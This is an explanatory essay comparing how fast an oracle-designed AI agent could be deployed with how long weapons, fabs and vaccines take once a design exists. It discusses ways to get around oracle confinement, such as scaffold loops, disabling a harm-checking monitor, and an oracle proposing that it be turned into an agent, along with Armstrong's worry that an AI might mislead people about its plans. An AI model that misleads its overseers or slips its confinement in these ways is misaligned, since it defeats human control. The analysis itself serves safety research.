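# How fast an agent designed by a question-answering superintelligence could be put to work, compared with weapons and factories

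## Oracles, agents and the claim that a design can be running in days

In writing about AI safety, an oracle is an AI that only answers questions. An agent is an AI that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and carrying out actions without a person approving each one. If someone wants to win a contract, an oracle can give them a plan, while an agent can also send the emails.

Interest in oracles comes mostly from interest in superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than any human at practically every kind of thinking. A superintelligent oracle seems cautious because it only answers questions and leaves the acting to people. But its holder (the person, company or state that controls the oracle and can put questions to it) could ask it to design an agent. A new weapon or a new kind of factory still has to be built from its design, whereas an agent is software, and the computers to run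 it may already be in place. One might therefore expect the agent to be working much sooner, perhaps within days.

A modern AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, which anyone with access can copy like any other file. A training run is the computation that produces the weights, and the final run is the one whose result the developer uses. Post-training is further training of an existing model, by examples or by trial and reward, to change what it does. Inference is running a trained model to get outputs. Compute is computing power, which people count in chips or in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). A scaffold is ordinary code that calls a model in a loop, gives it tools and memory, and carries out what it proposes.

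### Where an oracle stops being an oracle

This section uses "oracle" in a sense closer to the one in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) than to the one in computer science. That paper starts from a system that people confine so that it can affect the outside only by answering questions over a single output channel. In computer science, an oracle is a black box that instantly solves a given problem, computable or not, as a reader points out under the entry *Oracle* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment.

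A question-answering system can still affect the outside world through its answers. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) classes a question-answering model that interacts with a persistent world as an agent whose actions are text, though it has less bandwidth for acting than other agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a subtler case called performative prediction, in which people read a forecast and behave differently, changing the odds of the event, even if the oracle only predicts as accurately as it can.

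*Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) uses yet another definition, counting an oracle as agentic if it directs its own work towards a goal (splitting up the question, writing its own intermediate queries, deciding when to stop) or has access to an environment such as files, databases and the web. The caller can't tell whether an oracle is agentic, since it returns a response either way.

When measuring how long it takes to turn an oracle into an agent, the useful test is who acts on the answer. A system that only returns a reply is an oracle, however elaborate its internal search. A system that edits the holder's files while "answering" is already an agent, so there is no conversion to time.

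### Bostrom's types, and why they turn into one another

In chapter 10 of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted possible superintelligences into four types. *Superintelligence 15*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, summarises most of the scheme. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command, then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in pursuit of possibly very long-range aims. The fourth type, the tool, is a system that its builders did not design to show goal-directed behaviour. In the group's next discussion, *Superintelligence 16*, one participant suggests a plainer test, which is that a tool always waits and by default does nothing. Genies and sovereigns are agents in the sense above, because nobody approves their individual steps.

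Bostrom's main point about oracles, genies and sovereigns is that each could stand in for the others. A genie commanded only to answer questions works as an oracle. An oracle can describe the easiest way to carry out a command, and people who follow its instructions get what a genie would have produced. The oracle could even write out the genie's source code. In Bostrom's view, the types therefore differ in how people can control them rather than in what they can ultimately do. People can confine an oracle physically and electronically, but confining a genie is much harder, and confining a sovereign makes no sense.

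The box confines the oracle, but an agent design leaves it as an ordinary answer. Bostrom says little about the resulting delay beyond remarking that initial differences in convenience and speed between the types of system would be small compared with the safety an oracle provides, if that kind of safety were the only consideration. He does not estimate how long it would take to turn the design into a working agent.

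Holden Karnofsky, who seems to have introduced the idea of "tool" AI in 2011, gave a compact account of how similar tools and agents are. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a long essay against his position, quotes it. Both programs first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a set of data D. The tool then summarises the calculation for a user, while the agent executes A. Karnofsky meant this as reassurance that programmers who can separate calculating from executing can choose the harmless second step. But where the steps separate cleanly, the tool's owner can also turn it into an agent by replacing the summary step with a scaffold that executes A.

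Someone with a superintelligent oracle would still have a reason to build an agent, because people are slow. The essay applies Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can be sped up by improving only some of its steps. If a human overseer accounts for half of the time each decision takes, no improvement to the machine can make the whole process more than twice as fast. In general, if the human share of the time is h, the speed-up can never exceed 1/h. The delay depends heavily on how often the person has to step in. *Superintelligence 15* points out that a daily check-in would add little delay if the AI did an enormous number of tasks in between, while requiring a person to understand every internal decision would nearly halt the work. An oracle is near the slow end of that range, since people carry out every action themselves.

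### An agent design that nobody asked for

In the short piece *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong argues that the holder of an oracle does not have to go looking for an agent design. He writes about tool AIs that propose plans and leave people to carry them out, which includes any oracle that takes questions about plans.

When someone asks a question-answering AI for the best plan to reach a goal, the plan has to be realistic and stay within the energy, money and social power of the AI's controller. Better plans use these resources more effectively. The AI is also one of the controller's resources, and it is clever and may be able to improve itself. So for almost any goal, the best plan is some version of "turn me into an agent AI with that goal", and the smarter the AI, the better that plan becomes.

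The plan could instead be a complicated scheme that turns the AI into an agent as a side effect, or one that copies its software into an agent design. It could also be an arrangement under which people consult the AI so often, and follow its advice so faithfully, that they end up acting for it. The word "want" in the title is meant loosely. Armstrong worries that an AI with the wrong preferences might mislead people about what its plan would do, but the core of the argument doesn't depend on the AI having desires. It assumes only a search that ranks plans by how well they would work and counts the AI among the available means.

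A commenter objected that a tool told to do some finite thing and then stop would not create an agent, because the agent would not stop. Armstrong answered that "suggest a plan and stop" ends the suggesting without limiting what the plan contains. That seems right, but it seems to apply to fewer cases than the argument claims. The same commenter remarked that a request for the way to Tunbridge Wells does not bring back the route to Timbuktu, and most questions are like that. Armstrong's argument applies only if the question is open-ended and the search is wide enough to include changes to the AI. He conceded that he had a toy example, and that finding out how far it generalises was "a much longer project".

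Even this weaker version of the argument matters for timing. A holder who asks how to run a business better or defend a network may get an agent design in reply. Because the plan has to fit the holder's resources, the design would tend to be one that the holder's own computers can run.

### The argument for days

The speed claim comes down to four premises.

1. The oracle can give a complete agent design: program code, plus training instructions where the design needs a trained model.
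2. That design is information.
3. Information needs no prototype, no tooling and no materials.
4. The computers that the design needs already exist, and the holder controls them.

Therefore the holder can have an agent at work within days, where the blueprint of a weapon only starts a building project.

Some oracles could not provide a design for an agent. One of Arbital's examples reports only whether a theorem has a proof in set theory. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a list of answers that people believe to be safe, or can send only messages shorter than the shortest dangerous one. In one of their illustrations the limit is 5 bits. A modest program of 100 kilobytes is 800,000 bits, so it would take 160,000 such answers. The holder could not simply run many of these oracles side by side, because pieces that are safe alone can be dangerous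 when joined. Armstrong and O'Rourke want each answer checked and rewarded before the next question. At one answer a day, the program would take more than four centuries.

Their other proposal, the counterfactual oracle, can give answers of any length. It earns its reward only on rare occasions when a random event hides the answer from everyone and an automatic system scores it, so the questions must be ones that such a system can score. In their medical example, the oracle's opinion of a treatment is useful only if somebody tests the treatment whenever the answer stays hidden. By the same logic, getting useful agent designs would require an automatic system that builds the hidden agents and tries them out before any person has read the code, and it isn't clear that this would be safe.

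Still, this section assumes for the sake of argument that an oracle could write out an agent's design. Someone who wants an agent will not pick an oracle that can say only yes or no, and present-day engineering cannot settle what a superintelligence could write down. It does offer plenty of evidence on the remaining premises, which concern files, machines and schedules.

The claim that an agent design can be running in days depends on the finished agent, as well as the design, being information. A missile blueprint is information too, but its owner still has to build the missile, whereas anyone with an agent's code and weights already has the agent. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* gives the standard reason to find this impressive, which is that an AI needs to learn a skill only once, and after that people can copy it as often as they like. But a design that calls for a new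 model describes how to produce the weights without including them, so someone still has to train the model before the agent can run.

The claim that information needs no prototype is true of copies of a program but not of its first working version, since programmers spend much of their time on earlier versions that don't work. A program does not require new tooling or materials, as long as the machines to run it already exist.

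The claim that a design can be running in days assumes that suitable computers are already available. An oracle has to run on something, so some hardware for inference exists wherever an oracle does. But that hardware may not be able to train a new model in a reasonable time, and the oracle's holder may not be able to commandeer it. For example, a government that can dictate the questions put to a company's oracle may not control the company's chips.

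Even if every premise holds, the argument shows only that the holder need not finish a building project before running the agent, not that the agent could be running in days. That conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that, once the delays that dominate physical projects are removed, no delay of comparable length remains.

### When the clock starts and stops

Conversion time is the time from delivery of the agent design to an agent doing useful work without step-by-step human approval.

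Conversion time starts when the holder has the complete answer, so it excludes the years spent building the oracle and the time spent working out what to ask. If the design has a fault and the holder goes back to the oracle for a correction, the count continues. Otherwise every failed design would restart it, and conversions would look fast however long they took. For a fair comparison, a weapon's conversion time should run from the finished blueprint through every redesign until a working unit does its job.

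An agent counts as put to work once it completes a task that its holder wanted done, to a standard the holder accepts, with nobody approving the steps along the way. A program can start within minutes of delivery and still be useless because it repeats the same steps, lacks the passwords for the systems it needs, or makes mistakes confidently. If the design needs a new model, the first program to run is the training code, and its launch begins the longest wait. This measure excludes the further time the agent may need to make its holder rich or win a war.

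Outsiders' warning time is the time between the first visible sign of a conversion and a working agent. It can be close to zero even when the conversion takes months, if no sign is visible until late.

Four stages could use up the time between start and stop. The holder has to get hold of enough compute. If the design needs new weights or changes to old ones, the training has to run. Debugging covers finding out that the agent does not do what it should, and fixing that. And integration connects it to the accounts, data, tools and permissions without which it can't do anything for anyone. If the stages run strictly in sequence, then

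conversion time = compute + training + debugging + integration.

If the stages overlap, the total falls somewhere between the longest single stage and this sum. The total depends heavily on the kind of agent design, because one that reuses an existing model unchanged sets the training term to zero. If a flaw shows up only in the trained model and only new weights will fix it, the holder has to train again. With n rounds of this, the training and debugging terms become n × (training + debugging), so a training run that seemed acceptably short once may end up accounting for most of the total.

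## How long physical inventions take once the design exists

How much longer a weapon or a factory takes than an agent depends on the work left once the blueprint exists. A physical project usually goes through design, prototyping, tooling, materials, testing and production. These stages overlap, and a failure often sends the project back to an earlier one. A perfect blueprint would remove only some of this work.

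### What a perfect blueprint would remove

If an oracle gives its holder a missile blueprint that is correct in every detail, the holder can skip the design stage and most of the redesign. In ordinary projects, redesign takes up time in every later stage, because engineers build something, watch it fail and go back to the drawings.

Engineers build a prototype to find out whether a design works. If they were already certain it would, the prototype would just be the first missile. That would shorten the prototype stage but not eliminate it, because someone would still have to build the missile. First units tend to be slow to build, since workers make them largely by hand before a production line exists.

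Tooling means the moulds, jigs and special machines that make the parts. The blueprint can list the tooling and materials, but the holder has to make or order them all. A clever blueprint helps mainly by reducing the need for new tooling and materials. If the oracle knows what the holder has in the warehouse, it can choose a design that uses it.

Testing is harder to classify, because tests both find faults and convince people. A perfect design has no faults to find, but the holder can't tell that it is perfect, and neither can the pilot who has to carry the missile or the official who has to license it. How much testing the holder can skip depends on how much these people trust the oracle.

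A good design can make a missile easier to manufacture, but each missile still needs its own set of parts, and a factory can make only a limited number of missiles a month.

### Twelve years for a major weapon

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for the US Congress, reviews the Defense Department's most expensive weapons every year. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 programmes with a combined cost of more than $2.4 trillion. On average, a major programme now expects to take just over 12 years from its start to its initial operational capability, when some units have the weapon in a minimal usable form and can operate and maintain it. That figure is partly a forecast. The 43 major programmes that have already reached this point took 11 years on average. Another 17 expect to take about 12.4 years, and GAO suspects that many current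 plans are too optimistic.

These twelve years include much of the design work, because GAO counts from the start of the programme. They therefore don't measure how long it takes to convert a finished design into a weapon. GAO's sample also consists of the Pentagon's most expensive purchases, such as aircraft carriers and missile submarines, and a smaller weapon would presumably take less time.

Much of the delay comes from starting without a sound design. The Pentagon has a rapid route for weapons that it can prototype or field within five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programmes that took this route began with immature technology. GAO usually counts a technology as mature at level 7 on the technology readiness scale (level 6 for satellites), but some of these programmes started at level 3 or 4. By contrast, the F-15EX, a new version of a long-serving fighter, began with all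 its critical technologies at level 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years. The programme to put new engines on the B-52 bomber also began on the rapid route, but is now expected to take 14 years to reach an initial capability.

A perfect blueprint at the start would have saved the Navy's Constellation frigate program years. The Navy cut the class from 20 ships to two in November 2025, after years of changes to the design.

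An oracle could not make a technology mature just by describing it, however, because the readiness scale records what people have demonstrated under realistic conditions. A correct drawing of a new missile seeker would start near the bottom of the scale, like any other drawing. GAO has found that moving up even one level can take several years, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines*, a news report on the same assessment. With a perfect design, the tests would succeed the first time, which should shorten the process considerably, but people would still have to run them.

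Procurement procedure is a second cause of delay, though much of it might be waived in an emergency. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) criticises a process in which the Pentagon has to secure long-term funding before it knows what the military needs. Officials also have an incentive to commit money quickly so that another programme doesn't get it. One result is that the Army has made three attempts in eight years to acquire an augmented-reality headset. Nearly 10,000 headsets of the first two versions were produced, but they do not meet soldiers' needs and will go into storage.

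Other delays would remain even if the design were perfect and the rules were suspended. Breaking Defense reports that the first 13 follow-on ships of the latest destroyer type are 55 months behind schedule, partly because of design changes and partly because the shipyards struggle to hire workers and get supplies. Contractors finished a new missile-warning satellite in January 2026, four months late, and it then had to wait until at least October because the launch schedule was full. But the second battery of the Army's new hypersonic missile slipped by at least six months because the production instructions were missing, inconsistent or unclear, and an oracle could presumably have written better ones.

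GAO's average mixes all these causes, so any estimate of how much each one contributes is a guess. If the F-15EX were typical, a mature design and a quick procedure would cut twelve years to five, so design and procedure would account for more than half of the usual delay. But the F-15EX is only one case, and it was closely based on an aircraft that factories had been building for decades, so it also had a head start on tooling and suppliers.

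Software projects can be delayed this long too. In late 2025 the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling OCX, a new ground control system for GPS satellites, after more than 13 years and $7 billion. GAO had found in 2019 that the developers were not incorporating user feedback, which left a growing list of unsolved problems. OCX had no shortage of computers to run on, so a project can be slow even when it has no physical parts to build.

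### Chip factories, where builders already know the design

Chip factories, or fabs, give a better idea of how much time is still needed once the design is known, because the firms that build them have usually built others.

*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a policy brief for a research centre at Georgetown University, covers about 635 chip fabs built worldwide between 1990 and 2020. Production began an average of 682 days, or nearly 1.9 years, after construction started, not counting permits and other preparation. Japan was fastest, at 584 days, and Southeast Asia slowest, at 781. The US average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, when China averaged 675.

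The largest plants, which can start at least 100,000 wafers (the discs from which chips are cut) a month, took about as long as the others, with regional averages between 655 and 731 days. The time therefore seems to depend more on the order in which the work has to happen than on the amount of work.

*Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction*, by the fab builder Exyte, gives an average of 19 months for a fab in Taiwan, from permitting and design to handover. Semiconductor Digest reports a talk in which Herbert Blaschitz, an Exyte executive, put the figure at 38 months in the United States and 34 in Europe. He was also promoting a digital planning service that Exyte sells. The American figure runs until the plant can start making wafers, which may be later than handover, so the two-to-one ratio may slightly overstate Taiwan's advantage. VerWey's figures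 show a smaller gap, with 642 days in Taiwan and 918 in the United States during the 2010s. If the American plants are comparable, VerWey's 918 days (about 30 months) would leave roughly eight of Exyte's 38 months for permits and design.

Taiwanese builders are the fastest in the world, even though their drawings have about half the detail of Western ones. Blaschitz says this is because they do the job every day and don't need the rest, and because they have an excellent supply chain. An oracle could write out for a novice crew what a Taiwanese crew already knows, which would probably narrow the gap in speed. But it would be unlikely to make the novices faster than the experts unless the oracle also came up with a radically simpler kind of factory.

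C. C. Wei, chief executive of TSMC, an experienced Taiwanese chipmaker, told investors in April 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one or two to ramp up, according to Culpium's *TSMC to Musk*. He was commenting on a rival's plans, so he had some reason to stress the difficulty, but his range is consistent with VerWey's data.

Much of the builders' wait is for machinery. Exyte puts equipment at over 80 percent of a fab's capital cost. VerWey says one of the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto wafers ships in 40 freight containers, on 20 trucks and three cargo planes. If an oracle's blueprint called for a new type of machine, someone would have to build that machine first.

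### A bomb, a jet and a vaccine

The physical projects described so far look as slow as the argument for days assumes. But others have gone from an idea to a working object in weeks or months, and a fair comparison has to include them.

In January 1991, during the Gulf War, the US Air Force found that its 2,000-pound bombs could not destroy Iraq's hardened command bunkers. A new bunker-busting bomb was still about 20 weeks away. *Twenty-three days...a point in time* (Snyder, 2011) describes the work on a faster alternative at the Watervliet Arsenal, an Army gun factory in New York. A former Army officer at the aerospace company Lockheed had suggested making the casings from 8-inch howitzer barrels that the Army had in storage. The request reached the arsenal on 25 January, and machinists worked around the clock to shorten the barrels and bore them out. The first two casings for the bomb,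 which became known as the GBU-28, were ready by 17 February. An aircraft dropped a test bomb in Nevada on 24 February, and on 27 February another destroyed a bunker near Baghdad.

Accounts differ on how long the GBU-28 took. Snyder counts 23 days from the request to the delivery of the first casings. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, gives 28 days for development and deployment. Kopp (2005), in *Raytheon / Texas Instruments GBU-28 Bunker Buster*, counts two weeks from the decision on a specific design to the first use in combat. Kopp's count is the closest to a conversion time, because engineers were still settling the specifications in the second week of February. A senior commander approved the project on 14 February, 13 days before the bomb was used.

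According to Kopp, Watervliet needed 12 hours to assemble the first casing, and filling a casing with explosive took 37 hours. Around the time of the approval, engineers at Texas Instruments began adapting the software that steered an existing bomb. The first modified guidance units reached the Air Force on 20 February, several days after the first casings.

The Air Force developed the GBU-28 quickly because it cut down the testing and most of the parts already existed. Engineers did a minimal set of wind-tunnel tests in one week; a full set could have taken up to two years. They dropped one test bomb, compared with about 30 for most Air Force bombs, and finished the test programme and the paperwork after the war. The barrels came from storage, the nose cones from a batch that a supplier was making for another bomb, and the guidance units from an existing weapon, and the aircraft were already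 in service.

The XP-80, the prototype of an early American jet fighter, is another example. According to Ortensie's *75th Anniversary of the P-80*, an Air Force history, the Army Air Forces invited Lockheed to propose a jet in May 1943, and a month later the company offered to build one in about 180 days. It received a letter contract six days after that, as Aerotech News reports. Lockheed rolled the aircraft out on day 143, and it first flew on 8 January 1944, according to Air & Space's *Shooting Star*. The formal contract seems to have come later, since Plane & Pilot's *This Incredible Plane* dates it to October 1943, four months after construction began.

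The often-repeated figure of 143 days includes design work, which Lockheed did alongside construction, so a finished blueprint might have saved some of that time. But the count stops before the first flight and covers only one prototype. More importantly, the Army Air Forces had asked for a jet that used an engine the British had already developed. Lockheed had started work on its own jet engine in the late 1930s, but did not have one ready to use. A perfect blueprint for the airframe would not have supplied an engine, and without the British one, according to HistoryNet, Lockheed would have had only a glider.

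Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine comes closest to software. It carries a genetic instruction, messenger RNA (mRNA), that a patient's cells follow. Its core design is therefore a sequence of letters, and Moderna could make a new sequence with methods it already had. Older vaccine types are slower to develop in the laboratory, according to Gigafact, because manufacturers must grow weakened viruses or make proteins.

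Chinese authorities shared the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020. Moderna and its partners at the US National Institutes of Health settled on the vaccine's sequence two days later. Moderna completed the first batch for human trials on 7 February, 25 days after the design was final, and shipped it on 24 February after testing it. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, 63 days after the design was final, according to Moderna's *Developing COVID-19 Vaccines in Record Time* (2020). US regulators authorised emergency use in December, about eleven months after the design was final, according to a timeline from the law firm Goodwin.

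Each trial had to wait for the results of another. Before its final, large trial could begin, Moderna needed safety and immune-response data from the first trial after volunteers had had their second dose, a safety report from the second trial, and results from animals (Moderna, 2020). But production could overlap with testing. By 1 May 2020, long before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, Moderna had a US government award of up to $483 million and an agreement with the manufacturer Lonza that aimed at up to a billion doses a year.

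The vaccine is probably the best real example of a perfect blueprint, because the sequence chosen on 13 January was the one that people eventually received. It still took eleven months, because nobody could know the design was right without checking it and because production had to be scaled up. Someone who trusted the design completely, and was free to act on that trust, could have started giving out a first small batch within about four weeks. The holder of an agent's design will face the same question of trust, because that design may also be perfect but will come without proof.

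### Waiting for uranium

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, was urgent, well funded and approved by the government, yet it took about three years from the Army's takeover in 1942 to the finished bombs in 1945. It is a useful case because its two kinds of bomb depended on design work to very different degrees.

The uranium bomb had a simple design, which fired one piece of uranium into another inside a gun barrel. Scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory were so confident in it that they never tested a complete bomb before the attack on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. They finished the design by about February 1945, and by May the bomb was ready except for the uranium. Huge plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where construction had begun in early 1943, had to separate the rare explosive form of uranium from the common one a little at a time. Having a perfect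 design in 1942 would therefore hardly have brought the bomb forward at all.

The plutonium bomb needed much more design work. In mid-1944 Los Alamos concluded that the plutonium from its reactors would start to react too early in a gun, and turned most of its effort to squeezing a ball of plutonium with precisely timed explosives. The laboratory tested this design in July 1945. An oracle could have spared it that year of work. But the first large reactor at Hanford, in Washington state, had started up only in September 1944, and useful amounts of plutonium did not reach Los Alamos until 1945. So the laboratory did most of the design work while it would have been waiting for plutonium anyway.

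A better design might still have saved time at the plants. Nobody knew in 1942 which method of separating uranium would work best, so the project built plants for several, at enormous expense. An oracle could have picked the best method and given the engineers a working plan. They would have avoided some mistakes, but they would still have had to build the plant and run it until it had produced enough uranium for a bomb. A state that already operates such plants can produce the material far sooner, which is why governments watch them closely.

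### The importance of what the holder already has

Comparing an agent that takes days with a weapon that takes years mixes up the kind of invention with the resources people start with. The comparison assumes that the person deploying the agent already owns suitable computers, while the person building the weapon has little more than a blueprint. If the weapon builder were instead like the US Air Force in 1991, with barrels, guidance units, aircraft and a commander willing to skip tests, the gap would shrink from years to perhaps a week or two.

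An agent could also be slow to put to work. If its design needed a new kind of chip, it would have to wait for that chip to be made, and if existing fabs could not make it, the agent would take as long as a factory. A shortage of data-centre space could also delay the agent, although for less time.

Armstrong's point that a good plan fits the resources of the person who asks for it applies to bombs as well as to agents. Someone with an oracle who wanted a weapon quickly would ask for one they could make from the parts and tools they already had, and a superintelligence would presumably be better at finding such a design than the officer who remembered the howitzer barrels. So an oracle that speeds up agents could also cut years from physical projects, at least those that don't depend on a scarce material.

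Software still has two advantages. The first is that it is easier to copy. The GBU-28 effort had produced four casings by the time the bomb was used, and each further bomb needed another barrel, a guidance unit and more explosive, while another copy of an agent needs only a computer to run on.

The second advantage is that computers are general-purpose. A computer can run any program that fits in its memory, and an AI chip can run models that nobody had thought of when the factory made it. Old howitzer barrels happened to have the right size and strength for a bunker-busting bomb, but they would have been useless for a vaccine. Moderna's production methods were more flexible and could make many different mRNA sequences, but they could not make a jet. The owner of a large stock of AI chips is therefore much more likely than the owner of a warehouse or a machine shop to already have what the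 oracle's next design needs.

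## Four kinds of agent design and what each needs

An oracle asked to design an agent could answer with anything from a page of code to the plans for a new chip. How soon the agent could be put to work depends mostly on which kind of design the oracle provides.

The quickest design is usually a scaffold around a model that the holder already has, possibly the oracle itself. It needs no training. A post-training design, which gives an existing model further practice at acting, needs a copy of the weights, chips that can train the model as well as run it, and practice material such as worked examples or tasks that a computer can grade. A new model trained from scratch also needs a large body of data, and usually far more compute for much longer. Finally, a design may call for chips or machines that nobody has made yet, which would have to be manufactured first.

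All of these designs still have to go through debugging and integration, but they differ in the other two stages.

| Design | What must exist beforehand | Compute | Training | Debugging | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program with no model | An ordinary computer | Almost none | None | Yes | Yes |
| Scaffold | A capable model that the holder can run or question | Enough to run the model | None | Yes, by editing code | Yes |
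| Post-training | Weights, practice material, chips suited to training | Moderate | Short | Yes, sometimes with more training | Yes |
| New model | Training data and a large group of connected chips | Large | Long | Yes, sometimes with a new run | Yes |
| New hardware | Factories, machines and materials, plus whatever the software needs | Has to be manufactured | Depends on the software | Yes, hardware included | Yes |

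In the limiting case, the agent is a program with no model. The oracle writes ordinary code that chooses every action, and the holder runs it. Present-day models can already write such code in some narrow settings. AutoHarness, a system described in *SoL-Pi* (2026), gets a model to write code that blocks bad moves in a particular environment, and sometimes code that chooses every move. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model, wrote such programs, which ran without calling a language model. It isn't clear how far this approach extends. An agent that has to read contracts or deal with angry customers needs to understand language, and nobody has written a program by hand that does this nearly as well as a trained model, though a superintelligence might.

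The oracle might also write out the weights of a finished model, which would skip the training too. A model with 100 billion weights of one byte each takes up 100 gigabytes, so an oracle that wrote 1,000 bytes a second would need more than three years to write them all. A thousand copies of the oracle could do it in little more than a day. But the oracle would first have to find the weights, and nobody knows whether that can be done with much less computation than training takes.

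### Putting a loop around an oracle

A scaffold can turn a system designed not to be an agent into one. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors propose a "Scientist AI", which explains observations and estimates the probability that a given answer to a question is true. It has no lasting goals and treats each question separately. But they acknowledge that a user could turn it into an agent, on purpose or by accident. The user would write a program that repeatedly asks it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the answer, and includes what happened in the next question.

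Bengio and his co-authors divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the ability to act on the world. Scientist AI supplies the intelligence. The program supplies the rest by acting through its tools, repeating the goal in every question, and keeping a log of past events as the memory that the oracle lacks. Bengio and his co-authors point out that the same method works on a language model that has only learned to predict text. If the prompt describes someone's goals, the model outputs a sample of what a person with those goals would presumably have written.

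An agent that works by imitation is only as good as whoever it imitates. The user can get around this by having the program ask the oracle, for each action a it could take next, how likely the goal is to be reached given that action and everything that has happened so far. The program then takes the action with the highest P(goal | history, a). This method draws on everything the oracle knows about consequences, but it takes many more questions. With 50 possible actions at each step, a job of 200 steps would need 10,000 questions.

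The proposed defence is a second copy of Scientist AI that estimates how much harm a question or answer could do and withholds the answer if the estimate is too high. A holder who runs the oracle on their own machines could presumably switch this off. Bengio and his co-authors accept that laws and treaties will be needed as well as technical measures.

Confinement is a more basic obstacle, because a loop needs a direct connection from the oracle's answers to the outside world, which a box is meant to prevent. If a person has to approve every answer first, the system is still an oracle.

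### Whether the loop or the oracle supplies the agency

Commenters on a forum post about *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argued about whether Scientist AI would really differ from an agent. One claimed that Scientist AI is already an agent if people act on its advice in any way. Another replied that this must depend on how developers train a model rather than on how people use it. A third suggested that the model and the way people use it might together make up an agent even if neither is one alone.

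The forum user mattmacdermott, apparently the paper's co-author Matt MacDermott, thought the first commenter's claim was clearly wrong. He argued that powerful agents are worrying because their outputs are selected to bring about certain outcomes even if people try to prevent them, while an oracle selects its answers by something like truth, whatever its users mean to do with them. But he agreed that people could get more agency out of an oracle by asking it for plans or by connecting it to the world in a feedback loop. He was much less worried about plans than about feedback loops, which he thought could in principle produce dangerous agency as easily as training a model by reward over long tasks.

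The paper contrasts a chess-playing AI, which prefers winning to losing, with a classifier, which has no preferences. The paper's main critic in the discussion, raymond d, doubted that the line between the two was so sharp. He pointed out that he could train a classifier to rate chess moves, and that someone would only have to treat the ratings as moves to get a chess player. He also thought that people might build an agent around an oracle by accident, as soon as its outputs had some consistent effect on the world.

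Both of them accept that a loop can turn an oracle into an agent, so the source of the agency hardly affects the timing. The quality of the resulting agent matters more. In *All of Ediz Ucar's Comments + Replies*, a page of forum posts, Ucar argues with the AI researcher David Krueger. Krueger had suggested that developers who avoid reward-based training, and other methods that seem designed to produce agents, probably won't get agents for a long time. Ucar answered that simple scaffolding around a perfect oracle seems enough to build a highly agentic system, and that if one group builds a powerful oracle, someone will soon make an agent. Krueger did not dispute that someone else would.

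If Krueger is right that acting well takes special training, a scaffold alone would give the holder a clumsy agent, and the conversion time would have to include some training. Ucar's case is stronger for a perfect oracle than for a very good one, because a perfect oracle can answer "what should the program do next?" correctly every time, and practice would not improve on that.

### Models that already write agent designs

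Today's models can already write scaffolds. In an early study, *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) had one model, the "meta agent", design agents as runnable code. They gave it a framework of fewer than 100 lines, with basic functions such as sending a question to a model. The meta agent only had to write one function, which takes in a task and returns an answer.

The search could start from an archive of designs by people, such as one that makes a model reason step by step before answering. In each round, the meta agent read the archive, described a new idea, turned it into code and reviewed its own work twice to check that the idea was new. The system then tested the design on a set of questions. If the code crashed, the meta agent could revise it up to five times. The design and its score went into the archive for the next round.

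The whole search was small. It ran for 25 rounds on the ARC puzzles, in which a solver has to work out the rule that changes one coloured grid into another. Each design attempted 20 puzzles five times, for 2,500 attempts in all. GPT-4 designed the agents, which ran on the cheaper GPT-3.5.

On maths problems in several languages, the best design the search found scored 53.4%, against 39.0% for the best human design. On reading comprehension, the scores were 79.4 and 65.8 out of 100. The gains were much smaller on science questions (34.6% against 31.6%) and on a test covering many subjects (69.6% against 65.9%). Hu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge to answer these questions, and no arrangement of calls to a model can add knowledge it lacks. This limit should matter less when the model is a superintelligent oracle.

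The designs also did well on models other than the one they were made for, though some did better than others. On Claude Sonnet, a stronger model, one design solved 48.3% of the ARC puzzles, compared with 39.3% for the best human design. But the design that had done best on GPT-3.5 solved only 38.7% on Sonnet. A holder who changes the model inside a scaffold will therefore probably need to test the scaffold again.

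Hu and colleagues tested their agent designs only on questions with a single answer. None had to send an email or repair a program over many steps, so the experiments are limited evidence of how well the designs can act.

Later work has found weaknesses in the search method but has moved on to harder jobs. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, found that showing the meta agent all its earlier designs worked worse than showing it none. An approach modelled on evolution did better. The automatic designs were cheaper overall than human designs on only two datasets, and only after more than 15,000 uses. A holder who wants one agent quickly may not care about that, but it suggests that most of the cost comes from trying designs out.

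*Meta-Harness* (2026) gives the job to a coding agent, which can read the code of all earlier scaffolds and the records of what they did, and decides for itself what to change. *HarnessFlow* (2026) adds a method for choosing which earlier design to build on, because the budget for testing new ones is limited. But the gains may not carry over to new work. Wang and colleagues, cited in *SoL-Pi*, found limited improvement on tasks the search had not used, and warned that results can be inflated when the search and scoring tasks overlap.

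*The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026) tests whether current AI agents can build other agents unaided. The best designs for software repair and command-line work were simple loops in which a model picks from a small set of tools. None of the best designs for reasoning tasks used the elaborate planning structures common in research papers. The less successful builders settled on a minimal design too early and stopped improving it. Many also lost track of time and were cut off at the time limit.

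The code for a scaffold can be short, and an oracle far below superintelligence could probably write it. Fitting it to a particular job takes more work. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) describes engineers building special code checkers, logging systems and structured documentation so that an agent could navigate their software, and calls for automating this work. An oracle could write all of these, but only if it knew what the holder's systems looked like.

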